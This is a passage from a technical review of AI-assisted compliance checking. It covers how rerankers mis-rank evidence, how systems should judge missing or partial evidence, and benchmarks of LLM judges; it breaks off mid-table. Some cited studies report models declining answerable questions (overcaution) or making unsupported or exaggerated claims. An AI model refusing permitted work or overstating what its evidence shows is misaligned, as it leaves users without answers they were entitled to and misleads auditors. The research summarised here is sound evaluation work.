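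Fact-checking is the closest of the three to compliance work, since both start from a statement and look for evidence that settles it. To explain the errors, Hagström and colleagues calculated for each query

> separation = highest similarity of any gold passage − highest similarity of any other passage

with BM25 as the measure of similarity. The rerankers did well when the separation was high and tended to fail when it was low, which means that other passages shared more words with the query than the evidence did. In the example, the separation is negative, because D shares fewer words with the requirement than A does. A second cause of errors was missing context. Some gold passages made sense only to a reader who knew which document they came from, as an annex entry often does.

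Evidence that requires a further step of reasoning is even harder to rank. *Inferential Question Answering* (2026) tested five rerankers on questions whose supporting passages imply the answer without stating it, and found that they improved only marginally on the first-stage search. Passage D is an example, since it gives the date of the test but doesn't say that the next one is overdue.

### The wrong year, the wrong version, the wrong plant

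Project files often contain several editions of the same document. The edition that applies is usually named on the title page, but a reranker that receives a passage from page 40 doesn't have that information.

Subedi and colleagues tested reranking on the Wyoming transport documents and on five public collections. They took the 30 best passages from an embedding search, reordered them with a common cross-encoder, bge-reranker-v2-m3, and kept ten. With an ordinary search of the whole index, reranking raised the share of fully supported answers on all the public collections, by 2 to 8 percentage points. On the Wyoming documents, it lowered the share by 6.5 points. They explain that the embedding search had already ranked passages by the section, year and version that the answer needed, and the cross-encoder then promoted passages on the right subject from the wrong year or version. For instance,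 one question concerned the 2020 construction manual, but the index held more text from 2021.

The explanation is plausible, but the paper gives no count of wrong-year passages. A small language model judged the answers, and its verdicts on whether they were supported agreed only weakly with a human rater's. The share of correct answers fell by only half a percentage point, or one answer in 200.

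*Every Clause Counts* (2026) also found that most rerankers barely respond to conditions on the kind of document wanted. It measured how well rankings follow an added condition, such as a particular source, format or audience. Averaged over six types of condition, the strongest open reranker scored 14.5, GPT-4o scored 33.5, and a new system that checks each document's profile with separate questions scored 50.9. For conditions on the intended audience, the new system scored 52.1 and GPT-4o only 7.4. The new system did much worse on a second measure, where its result for conditions on the source was among its lowest.

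The permit-screening system in *Automated Call for Action* shows the same weakness with places instead of dates. It covers two coke plants at a Dutch steelworks, whose permit conditions use overlapping vocabulary. For each emission event, the system combines word and embedding searches by rank fusion, takes the best 16 of 42 conditions, and reorders them by a mixed score:

> final score = 0.8 × cross-encoder score + 0.2 × fused search score

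Both scores are first scaled to be comparable. The language model then receives the best eight conditions and writes a report.

With the cross-encoder, 47.3% of 74 reports cited a condition that applied only to the other plant, compared with 58.1% without it. Yet the cross-encoder put more of the other plant's conditions into the prompt, an average of 2.8 out of eight instead of 2.1. This is probably because it was trained on English and scored these Dutch texts by topic, ignoring which plant they applied to, but the study did not test this. The training language is also a weakness in itself, since nobody had checked how well the cross-encoder works on Dutch.

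The mixed score would also leave D below B. If both parts run from 0 to 1 in the example, D gets 0 from the cross-encoder because its raw score is the lowest. Even if D came first in the fused search, its total would be 0.20, while B would get at least 0.54 from the cross-encoder alone.

### Negation

A requirement can depend on a single negative word, such as "unpublished" in D. *NevIR* (2023) tests how models handle negation, using pairs of documents that differ only by a negation, with one question for each document. A model passes a pair only if it ranks the right document first for both questions. Random ranking passes 25% of pairs, but a model that ignores negation passes none, because it ranks the same document first both times.

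van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test and added newer models. People score 100%.

| Method | Pairs ranked correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Word-based search | 2.0–9.9% |
| Separate embeddings | 6.5–39.0% |
| Cross-encoders | 24.9–65.2% |
| Language models that rank a list | 11.4–77.3% |

The cross-encoder used in the Wyoming test reached 43.5%. Larger models didn't always do better. The best cross-encoder had 278 million parameters, while one with seven billion reached only 31.6%. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier.

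For compliance, however, a high score on this test can also be a drawback. If the requirement is that the project must publish the result, an auditor needs to see a passage describing the result as "unpublished" as much as one describing it as "published". A reranker that can't distinguish the two will score them alike, so both can reach the language model, but one that has learned to score documents higher when they agree with the query may rank the contrary evidence lower and cause a false pass. Phrasing the query as a neutral question ("Has the project published the result?") should reduce this risk, though none of these studies tested it.

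Ignoring negation does more harm when the requirement excludes something, as in "a test by a body other than the project's own team". A reranker that misses "other than" will give B a high score because of the words that disqualify it.

### Near-copies and missing text

A pointwise reranker scores each passage separately, so two nearly identical passages get nearly identical scores and end up next to each other in the ranking. Subedi and colleagues' California collection contains three yearly editions of one construction specification, each with more than 4,600 passages. If a clause doesn't change between editions, its three copies could take three of the four places in the top-k.

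It is unclear how often this leads to a wrong answer. When Subedi and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the evidence in one of their systems, the share of supported answers fell slightly, from 27.9% to 25.4%, rather than recovering. But that system gathered its evidence through several separate searches, and they ran the test to explain a different problem.

Cross-encoders also have a maximum input length, and the software cuts off whatever exceeds it. Nogueira and Cho limited the query and passage together to 512 tokens, and the query alone to 64, or roughly 50 English words. If a requirement with four elements is longer than that, the last elements do not affect the score, and the output does not show that they were cut.

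Some newer models accept more text. *State Space Models are Strong Text Rerankers* (2024) trained versions with limits of 512 and 1,536 tokens and went no further because earlier work had found only marginal gains from longer inputs. But those gains are averages over web documents, and a test date in the last row of a long table would still be lost. A passage of 800 characters fits easily within 512 tokens. In the permit study, three of the 42 conditions were too long for the embedding model's 512 tokens, and the cross-encoder's window had to hold both the condition and the event description. The longest condition reached the prompt for 73% of events under rank fusion alone, but for at most 3% with the cross-encoder. Its separately stored sub-clauses took its place, which may have been an improvement because they are more specific.

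### A score of .98 is not a 98% chance of compliance

Passage A's score of .98 is, at best, the probability that someone labelling web search results would call that one passage relevant to that one query. It doesn't measure whether the project meets the requirement, and a passage that proves a violation should score just as high as one that proves compliance. Because the score looks like a probability, readers who see it next to the verdict "met" on a dashboard may take it as the probability that the requirement is met.

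Even as probabilities of relevance, the numbers are unreliable, and for many models the training loss explains why. Instead of the pointwise loss, training can use a *listwise* loss, which compares the passages for one query with each other. *Rank-DistiLLM* (2024) gives a common form:

> loss = −ln( e^z⁺ / Σ e^z )

Here z⁺ is the raw score of the relevant passage, and the sum covers all passages in the list. Subtracting 3 from every raw score leaves this loss unchanged, because the factor e^(−3) cancels out. The order of the passages also stays the same. But after the sigmoid, the scores in the example become .75, .55, .48 and .07 instead of .98, .96, .95 and .60. A rule that keeps every passage above .5 would keep all four before the subtraction but only A and C after it. *Pairwise* losses, which compare two passages at a time, also depend only on differences between scores.

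Seetharaman, Zamani and colleagues observed this drift in *Scaling Laws for Cross-Encoder Reranking* (2026). As their pairwise models grew from 150 million to 400 million parameters, the ranking improved but a measure that depends on the size of the scores got worse, so a better reranker can have less meaningful scores.

### Where reranking helps

Despite these faults, reranking improves results on most collections. Nogueira and Cho's original model raised the score on MS MARCO from BM25's 16.7 to 36.5. The score for each question is 100 divided by the rank of the relevant passage, so second place gives 50, and a passage outside the top ten gives zero. These scores are then averaged over all questions.

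Seetharaman and colleagues found that further gains are predictable. They trained cross-encoders of six sizes, from 17 million to one billion parameters, on 100,000 MS MARCO queries, and had each reorder BM25's first 100 results. Ranking quality followed the curve

> quality = a − b × N^(−c)

where N is the number of parameters and a is a ceiling that the curve approaches. Curves fitted to models of up to 150 million parameters predicted the quality of the billion-parameter models with an average error of 0.012 to 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pairwise loss gave the best large model, which placed the relevant passage among the first ten for about 55% of questions. (The failures include questions for which BM25 hadn't found the passage at all.) These results concern relevance as MS MARCO defines it. They are no evidence that a larger model will prefer D to A.

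Better rankings can also lead to better answers. In *Rerank Before You Reason*, Sharifymoghaddam and Lin added a small cross-encoder to an agent that answers difficult questions by searching repeatedly and receives the five best documents from each search. Without reranking, the agent answered 41.4% of 830 questions correctly. Reranking the first 10 results raised this to 46.4%, the first 20 to 48.4% and the first 50 to 52.9%. A language model that ranked the candidates together did slightly better, at 56.0%, but needed more computing. The test stopped at 50 documents, so it doesn't contradict the decline that Jacob and colleagues found with longer lists.

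In the study closest to project documents, Maharjan and Yadav asked ten questions about policy guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They used a cross-encoder to reorder ten candidate passages and kept three. They report that reranking raised the average share of supported claims from .62 to .80, but the ten scores they publish for the reranked system average .70. The gain from .62 to .70 comes entirely from one question, whose answer scored 0 without reranking and .80 with it. Over the other nine questions, the averages are practically equal, and three answers got worse with reranking. This suggests that reranking can fix a failed search, but ten questions are too few to show how often it does.

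### Filters, diversity, thresholds and training

The permit study tested the most direct remedy for passages from the wrong version or place. It labelled every condition as belonging to one plant, the other or both, widened the shortlist from 16 to 32, and moved conditions for the wrong plant to the bottom. The share of reports that cited the wrong plant fell from 47.3% to zero, so the labels reliably separated the plants, which the cross-encoder couldn't do. However, the study used the same labels to filter and to evaluate, which partly guaranteed the drop, and the result doesn't prove that the remaining conditions were the right ones.

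In compliance systems, the same method can demote drafts and superseded editions. It should use the document's status and ignore dates in the text. A rule that kept only passages dated within the last 12 months would remove D, whose old date is one reason the project fails. Adding the document's title and section heading to each passage gives the reranker some of the missing context. In Hagström and colleagues' test, adding titles raised one cross-encoder's success from 68% to 78% on Wikipedia questions. Titles helped less on fact-checking (65% to 69%), probably because many web page titles were missing or wrong.

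Near-copies should be handled with a diversity rule, usually maximal marginal relevance, which fills the top-k one place at a time and lowers a passage's score if it resembles one already chosen. This wouldn't help D, since A, B and C aren't copies of each other. Reserving a place for each element of the requirement would help, because D is the only passage that mentions whether the result is public and so should get the place for "publish the result". Ju and Lee's poor results with split questions suggest that these places should supplement a ranking for the whole requirement, not replace it.

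Rerankers score passages on different scales, so an organisation needs to set its threshold using its own cases. If it has 100 past audits and their gold passages, for example, it can run the reranker on them and choose a threshold that 95 of the gold passages reach. It has to repeat this whenever it changes the model.

In-domain training addresses the root problem, which is how relevance is defined. If an expert marks D as relevant and A, B and C as not, the listwise loss is 4.25. Training then raises D's score and lowers A's the most, because A has the largest share of the total. On-topic passages that prove nothing are therefore the most useful negative examples.

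Such training has had mixed results. In van den Elsen and colleagues' experiments, a cross-encoder trained on about 950 pairs of documents improved from 35% to 71% on negation. It got worse at ranking ordinary web results, but much less when the team chose the model version that did best on both tasks together. In *Inferential Question Answering*, a reranker did worse after training on the new task.

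When a language model does the reranking, changing its prompt takes less work. After Hagström and colleagues adapted the prompt to fact-checking, GPT-4o ranked a gold passage first 83% of the time, up from 73%.

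## What should the verdict be when evidence is partial or missing?

A top-k search with k set to 3 always returns the three best-scoring passages, even if they only resemble the requirement and don't settle whether it was met. Suppose the project in the four-passage example had never written Annex 4. The search would still return A, B and C, the cross-encoder would still give them high scores, and the language model would receive the same prompt as when D exists but ranks fourth. A minimum relevance score wouldn't help, because A, B and C are all about outside tests.

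### Three situations behind one "not met"

A yes-or-no verdict gives the same answer in three situations that call for different responses.

| Situation | In the example | Sensible next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence of a breach | D reaches the model | The project commissions a test and publishes the result |
| No evidence found | D is in the file, but the search missed it | The system searches again |
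| No evidence exists | Nobody wrote Annex 4 | The assessor asks the project for proof |

A model can recognise a breach from the passages, but it can't tell the other two situations apart, because in both it receives only A, B and C. Distinguishing them requires information from outside the prompt, such as a log showing that the system has read the whole file.

The verdict also depends on how the question is worded. In A, B and C, "Has the project met the requirement?" can't be answered, but the answer to "Do these passages show that the project has met the requirement?" is no. The second question always has a defensible answer. However, readers may take the resulting "not met" as a finding about the project when it is only a finding about three passages.

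### What makes a set of passages sufficient

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, turned the idea of sufficiency into a formal definition. For a question Q and a set of passages C,

> C is sufficient for Q ⇔ the information in C yields at least one plausible answer A′ to Q

The passages must contain everything needed for a definitive answer, so incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory passages are insufficient. In the example, A, B and C become sufficient only with D. The definition doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance, so a system can apply it to a live case. The passages don't have to be true, so a fictitious entry in the annex could make them sufficient.

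To label many cases, Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the question, the passages and one worked example, and asked whether the passages were sufficient. The model was right on 93% of 115 cases with human labels. The published rates correspond to accepting 4 of 53 insufficient sets of passages and rejecting 4 of 62 sufficient ones. In compliance work, wrongly accepting a set is usually the more serious error because it can lead to a false pass.

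They then used the rater to study how models answered general-knowledge questions. When the passages were insufficient, the strongest models of the time often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Models also declined less often when they were given passages, whether or not the passages were sufficient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, since many of the passages contained the answer.

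When the passages were insufficient to answer the question, the models still answered correctly in 35–62% of cases. Often the answer came from their training data, which is unlikely to cover a project's private annex. Some of the other correct answers were lucky guesses, and a guess at a yes-or-no question, such as whether a project complies, is right about half the time. A builder who only counts matches with the experts' verdicts will therefore count some verdicts as correct that had no basis in the documents.

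Joren and colleagues advise against declining every time the passages are insufficient, because that would also discard correct answers. They propose *selective answering*, which uses logistic regression to combine the sufficiency label and the model's own estimate that its answer is right into one score, and answers only if the score reaches a threshold. A higher threshold generally means fewer answers, but a larger share of them are correct. Compared with using the model's estimate alone, adding the label raised that share by up to 2–10%, depending on the model, but made no difference for Gemma 2, a smaller model, on one set of multi-step questions.

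A compliance system would need a stricter version. Auditors have to show the evidence, so a "not met" that happens to be right without it is of little use to them, and declining to give a verdict does less harm than it does in general question answering. The sufficiency check also needs to cover all the passages together. For selective answering, the team used a more efficient rater that processed the text in blocks of 1,600 tokens and accepted the whole set if any one block was sufficient. If a policy defines the outside body and an annex far away gives the date, each block could fail even though the two together are sufficient.

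### Silence and near-misses in newer tests

More recent tests suggest that an instruction can stop a model from making up answers when its material doesn't cover the question at all. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), models answered three-part questions using reference material that often covered only one or two of the parts. By default, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim about 71% of the missing parts. The rate fell to 0% when Mohammadi added one sentence telling the model to use only the material and to point out what the material didn't cover. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 90% to 6%, but with the instruction it also withheld 7% of the answers that the material contained.

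The remaining errors were mostly exaggerations, such as changing "most programmes require 6.5" to "the score needed is 6.5". In the example, a similar error would be to change the promise in A of yearly outside tests into a statement that the tests take place. A stronger model, used as a judge, found such additions or exaggerations in 17% of Haiku's answers on covered parts, while Haiku found them in only 2% when judging its own answers. The test is small, with 30 cases by one author.

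Passages that come close to the answer are more of a problem than passages that don't address the question. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) asked models which disease a drug treats and gave them pages that named the exact disease, only the broader family of diseases, or neither. Every question had "not enough information to tell" as an option. Qwen2.5 7B chose it for 83.8% of the pages that named neither, but for only 55.3% of those that named only the family. Across three models of similar size, and after allowing for how the models answered without a page, pages naming only the family reduced abstention by 13.8 percentage points. About half the extra answers were wrong. Neither explicitly instructing models to decline such cases nor using a model twice the size solved the problem.

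Passage B is a near-miss of this kind, since it gives a recent date for the wrong type of test. Mohammadi's instruction might therefore stop a model from inventing a publication date but not from accepting B. But Rayeed and colleagues tested only small open models, so their result may not hold for the stronger models many auditors can use.

A model's confidence doesn't reliably show that evidence is missing either. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) used questions that a model can answer only by combining three pieces of evidence. With two of the three, the model's confidence was 0.71 but its accuracy was only 0.06. Each added paragraph had raised its confidence, whether or not it made the question answerable. A separately trained estimator stayed at 0.16 until the last piece was added. If a compliance model behaved the same way, it would grow more confident with each passage it read,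 even while required evidence was still missing.

Models can also be too cautious. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 was notably good at declining to answer when evidence was missing or contradictory, but it also declined 25.9% of the questions it had enough information to answer. GPT-5 declined 6.5% of such questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 4.6%. All three models are more than a year old, and the ranking may have changed since.

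Builders can easily miss these failures if they test a system only on empty files. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained a small fact-checking model on examples in which "not enough information" always came with an empty placeholder. The model scored perfectly on new examples of that kind. But given 54 cases where the evidence was on topic but proved nothing, it labelled none "not enough information" and most "supported". Training on near-misses raised the success rate to 69%. A useful test set for compliance therefore needs files with D removed and A, B and C left in place.

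### Full, partial and absent coverage

Saha and Shukla's method, PACE, labels each control as fully covered, partially covered or not covered. Partial coverage means the policies address the control but omit something important, such as who is responsible or how often a review takes place. The two researchers tested PACE on 1,007 controls and the real policies of two organisations, each about 80,000 words long.

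Two security researchers first labelled every control independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect), was 0.76 for one organisation and 0.71 for the other. Most disagreements were about whether coverage was full or partial. After discussion, they settled on these labels:

| Organisation | Full coverage | Partial coverage | No coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
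| A | 110 (10.9%) | 421 (41.8%) | 476 (47.3%) |
| B | 130 (12.9%) | 437 (43.4%) | 440 (43.7%) |

A yes-or-no system would have to count the partial cases, more than two-fifths of the total, as either "met" or "not met". Organisation A passes 53% of its controls if partial coverage counts as "met" and 11% if it counts as "not met". Under the stricter rule, a program that always answered "not met" would agree with the experts on 89% of A's controls and 87% of B's. Accuracy on yes-or-no verdicts is therefore a poor measure of performance on such a collection.

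PACE finds passages by embedding search, and a language model then chooses the label. Only if coverage is partial or absent do later steps list the gaps and suggest changes to the policy. Saha and Shukla compared this procedure with five simpler ones, using the same language model throughout:

| Procedure | F1, organisation A | F1, organisation B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PACE | 88.54 | 82.31 |
| Embedding search, reranking, one-step judgment | 74.20 | 69.77 |
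| Embedding search; label, gaps and advice in one step | 64.91 | 65.37 |
| BM25 search, then judgment | 55.95 | 54.28 |
| Search for whole documents, then judgment | 51.79 | 51.13 |
| No search, all policies in the prompt | 50.52 | 48.53 |

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reranking. The procedure with a reranker beats the other embedding search with one-step judgment by 9 and 4 points, but the latter also had to produce gaps and advice along with the label. The table also doesn't show whether PACE, which has no reranking step, would gain from one. The clearest result is PACE's lead over the third procedure, 24 points for A and 17 for B. Both search by embeddings, so the gain comes mainly from having the model decide the label before it does anything else.

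The scores also depend heavily on the model, and all the main models date from 2024 or early 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the best results. On organisation A's policies, the best of four models small enough to run in-house reached an F1 of only 48.65. Newer models would probably do better, but Saha and Shukla's results can't show by how much, or whether separate steps would still have an advantage.

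Even the best configuration mislabelled 94 controls for A and 152 for B. Most of the stronger models' errors were between neighbouring labels, and F1 doesn't show whether an error overstated or understated coverage. Saha and Shukla call it *false assurance* when the system reports full coverage and the experts found less. The opposite mistake mainly adds review time.

In their sample of 200 controls from organisation A, the first passage was relevant for 71.5% and sufficient by itself for 69.0%, so nearly every relevant passage was also sufficient. This seems to contradict the idea that relevant passages are often insufficient, but a passage counted as sufficient if it supported whatever label was right, including "partially covered". A policy that requires access reviews without naming a responsible person looks like good support for that label, but it can't show that no other document names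 the person.

### Counting silence as failure

Roman and colleagues also began with three possible answers: "compliant", "non-compliant" and "no evidence". In their final system, they counted "no evidence" as non-compliant, on the grounds that a vendor whose documents don't mention a control usually doesn't comply with it. Recall for failing controls rose from 55.00% to 85.33%.

The two percentages have different bases. The first refers to 40 controls with the correct label "non-compliant". The second refers to 75, because the change also moved 35 controls with the correct label "no evidence" into the failing group. The rates that Roman and colleagues published for GPT-4 with passages of 800 characters imply these counts before the change:

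| System's answer | Times given | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliant | 94 | 83 |
| Non-compliant | 31 | 22 |
| No evidence | 58 | 22 |

After the change, the system failed 89 controls (31 + 58), of which 64 should have failed and 25 were compliant. Only nine of the "non-compliant" answers had been wrong, so at least 16 of the 25 compliant controls must have received the answer "no evidence" and failed only because of the new rule. But the system also caught more of the 40 explicit breaches. It had labelled 22 of them "non-compliant", and now it failed at least 29, because it passed only 11 of the controls that should have failed.

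Roman and colleagues acknowledge that the new rule trades precision for recall. That trade is reasonable if an analyst checks every failure, but harsh if a vendor loses a contract over one. The rule also makes the verdict depend on the quality of the search. With their shortest passages, the system found evidence for only about 22% of controls, although evidence existed for about 80%. Under the new rule, most of the failures there would have come from how the software split the documents.

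Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, work out when silence justifies a "no". Let S(q) be the scope of the question and S(E) the scope that the evidence describes. Silence justifies a "no" only if

> the evidence is complete for S(E), and S(q) ⊆ S(E)

The second condition requires the evidence to cover everything the question asks about. For example, suppose the question is whether any paper at a conference has a certain phrase in its title. A complete index of the conference justifies a "no" if the phrase doesn't appear in it. The top 20 results of a keyword search don't justify a "no", and neither does a complete index of only the main track. Models from three families often treated partial evidence as complete. Changing the prompt mostly replaced this mistake with the opposite one, answering "unknown" when the evidence was complete.

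By this standard, the absence of evidence from a complete register can justify "not met", but its absence from the top-k passages never can. Passage D meets the standard because it includes the word "latest". If the entry read only "Outside test: 11 May 2024", a later test could be recorded on the next line, which could be in another passage.

It is fair to count missing evidence against a project only if the rules make the project responsible for supplying proof, as many grant conditions do, and the system has searched the whole file or the register where the evidence belongs. The project should also have a chance to send a missing document before the verdict becomes final. Even then, the record should read "not met for lack of evidence", because a project that forgot to attach a test report needs a different response from one that never ran the test.

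The model's own judgment is safer if missing evidence does not count as a breach by default. The fact-checking prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) offers three verdicts, "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient", and allows "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement that contradicts the claim. A compliance system can use such a rule to establish what the documents contain, then apply the burden of proof as a separate, visible step. PACE's labels don't allow this, because "not covered" can mean either that evidence is missing or that the documents show a breach.

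A system that has an "insufficient" label may still use it poorly. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that no system in a recent fact-checking competition scored above 0.1 on the categories for insufficient and conflicting evidence.

### Models notice what is there

Missing evidence is hard to judge partly because language models are worse at noticing missing text than at checking text that is present. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked which were missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average F1, 71.2, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6. On lists of changes to computer code, no model scored above 40.0.

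The models found added lines much more easily than missing ones. Three of them scored about 99.5 on poems with inserted lines and at least 86.2 on code. Scores were 56.9% lower on average when the task was to find omissions. Fu and colleagues suspect the attention mechanism is the cause, because it can only draw on tokens in the input and a gap has none. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average, which fits this explanation. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

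Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in a task closer to auditing. Some doctors use software that drafts a clinical note from a recorded consultation, and a second model often checks the draft against the transcript. The team built 500 pairs, each with a correct note and a copy in which they had removed, added or altered one fact. They tried eight designs for the checking model and measured how often each scored the faulty copy below the correct one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The results were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones.

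Telling the model to check for completeness as well made it flag more notes, but didn't make it much better at telling good notes from bad. With yes-or-no answers, it flagged 40–42% of the notes with an omission and 32% of the correct ones. Results improved when the system first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each one appeared in the note.

| Method | Omissions detected | False alarms |
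| --- | --- | --- |
| Best of the eight designs, one overall score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List of facts, separate check for each | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and checks in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The improvement is large, but even the best method missed almost two-thirds of the omissions. Both list methods failed when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A project file could mislead a checker similarly if a plan mentions "the published test results" in passing but the results were never published. None of the eight designs used the extra reasoning that many current models can do before answering, and a model from a second family did somewhat better on single notes.

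### One check for each element

A compliance system has an advantage over the clinical one because the requirement already lists the facts to look for, so the system doesn't need to extract them from a long conversation. In the example, the requirement calls for an outside body, a date within the last 12 months and a published result. The system can check for each of these separately instead of checking whether anything is missing in general.

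The questions have to refer to the same test. If a system asks separately whether outside tests exist, whether a test took place in the last 12 months and whether the project published a result, C suggests a yes to the first and B gives a yes to the second. Any published result, even from an older test, would complete a false pass assembled from different tests. Linking the questions prevents this:

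| Check | With A, B and C | With D as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is the date of the latest test by an outside body? | Not found | 11 May 2024 |
| Is that date within 12 months of 1 December 2026? | Not found | No |
| Did the project publish that test's result? | Not found | No |
| Verdict | Not shown | Not met |

A fixed rule determines the verdict. A requirement is "not met" if the evidence contradicts any element, even if other elements remain open. It is "met" if the evidence establishes every element. In all other cases it is "not shown", so that a gap in the evidence is not treated as a breach. The rule is asymmetric because a single passage can prove a breach, while proof of compliance has to cover every element.

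Splitting a requirement into more elements, each checked separately, produces fewer false passes but more unnecessary queries. Suppose each check is right 95% of the time and errors are independent. A project that lacks one element then gets a false pass in at most 5% of cases. But a fully compliant project gets the verdict "met" only 86% of the time with three elements (0.95³), and only 74% with six. The extra queries may be acceptable if "not shown" leads to another search rather than a rejection.

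The closest practical test comes from grant review. In *SAGE*, Varapaev, Chetvergov and colleagues (2026) split a foundation's eight criteria into 228 small checks and explicitly told the model which sections or attachments were missing. On 35 applications, the system's agreement with the foundation's reviewers had a kappa of 0.58, compared with 0.33 for a simpler system that used one prompt per criterion.

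The reviewers had seen SAGE's drafts before they gave their scores, which probably raised their agreement with SAGE. Kappa against the original reviews, which were written before SAGE existed, was 0.29, and SAGE's scores averaged 0.57 points higher than those reviews on a five-point scale. A detailed checklist evidently doesn't stop a model from scoring each item too high.

An unanswered check also makes a good query for the next search. "Date of the latest test by an outside body" is closer to the wording of D than the full requirement is, because the requirement also contains the testing interval and the duty to publish. The system would run this second search only if the first left a check unanswered, and would add the new passages to those it already had. If D is still not found, the assessor can see from the unanswered check that they need to ask the project for the date and published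 result of its latest outside test.

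## How does the language model misjudge passages it has been given?

Even when the model receives all four passages of the example, it can fail to recognise that A is only a promise, that the wrong people ran the test in B, or that the date in D is too old. To measure these errors separately from search errors, researchers give the model the evidence directly and compare its verdicts with those of experts.

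### AIReg-Bench

Marino and colleagues built AIReg-Bench, first released in 2025 and revised in February 2026, to test how well language models judge compliance with the AI Act. It contains 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented high-risk AI systems. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the excerpts because developers publish hardly any real documentation. The excerpts cover five articles of the Act and eight uses of AI, such as credit scoring and exam monitoring. The team steered the writing towards compliance in a third of the excerpts and towards a subtle violation in the rest.

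One excerpt describes a system that warns traffic controllers of hazards. Its developer trained it mostly on data from wealthy central districts. Outlying areas have about 35% of the roads but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system underestimates the risk there. The developer measured the problem, corrected part of it and added a warning for users. Three legal experts rated the probability that the system complies with Article 10, on data quality, at 2, 3 and 3 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Gemini 2.5 Pro rated it 3.

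Six people, all law students, law graduates or qualified lawyers, rated the excerpts, with three raters for each excerpt. Their agreement was moderate, largely because one rater was consistently severe and another generous. The benchmark therefore uses the median of the three scores as the right answer.

Ten models then rated the same excerpts. Each received the system description, the text of the article and the excerpt, so there was no retrieval. Weighted kappa in the table is a form of Cohen's kappa that counts an error of two points four times as heavily as an error of one. Bias is the model's score minus the experts' median, averaged over all excerpts.

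| Model | Weighted kappa | Bias | Exact match | Too high | Too low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.225 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.067 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.242 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.458 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | −0.150 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | +0.492 | 53.3% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
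| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | −0.108 | 41.7% | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 0.723 | −0.192 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | +0.258 | 40.0% | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.742 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

The best models come close to the experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the experts' median score on 113 of the 120 excerpts. When the weakest model, o3 mini, erred, it was almost always too lenient, scoring above the median on 54.2% of excerpts and below it on 1.7%. But five of the ten models were too severe on average.

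For a yes-or-no verdict, a scoring error matters only if it moves the score across the pass mark. If scores of 4 and 5 count as compliant, Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest F1 (0.913), even though it matched the experts' exact score on only 41.7% of excerpts.

These conditions were easier than a real audit. The team's instructions ruled out violations based on lies or missing details, required each excerpt to be free of contradictions, and told the writing model not to claim compliance. The team also told the judging models to ignore any self-assessment. A developer's real documents may well contain gaps, contradictions and praise for the developer's own work, so the scores probably overstate how well the models would judge them.

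### Why a harsher prompt didn't help

Marino and colleagues asked GPT-4o for "rigorous but fair" scores in their standard prompt. When they asked it to be critical and "harsh but fair" instead, its bias fell from 0.458 to 0.125, but its weighted kappa also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722, and its average error rose from 0.558 to 0.642 points.

The published averages are enough to show what happened. Let O be the number of points by which the model scores too high, averaged over all excerpts, and U the same for scores that are too low. Then

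> bias = O − U
>
> average error = O + U

| Prompt | O | U |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Harsh | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The harsh prompt removed about a quarter of the excess points but made the undeserved deductions five times as large. Almost two-thirds of the improvement in bias came from new errors that cancelled out old ones.

The prompt also made GPT-4o worse at telling better documentation from worse. The correlation between its ranking of the excerpts and the experts' fell from 0.842 to 0.791, whereas lowering every score by the same amount would have left the ranking almost unchanged. This is probably because "harsh" doesn't specify what to be strict about, so the model also marks down systems that deserve a high score. Naming the mistake, for instance by stating that a test by the project's own team doesn't count, should work better, as the worked examples did in Roman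 and colleagues' audit system.

### Newer models

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published AIReg-Bench scores for models released in 2026. The closest substitute is *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 2,458 cases. In each case, the model had to decide whether a long text produced by an AI system met one written criterion, much as a compliance system checks one element of a requirement. Some texts were research reports, averaging about 7,100 tokens, and others were logs of coding agents, averaging 49,400.

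The scores are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria that the judge labels as met and the share of unmet criteria that it labels as unmet, so guessing would score about 50.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding logs |
| --- | --- | --- |
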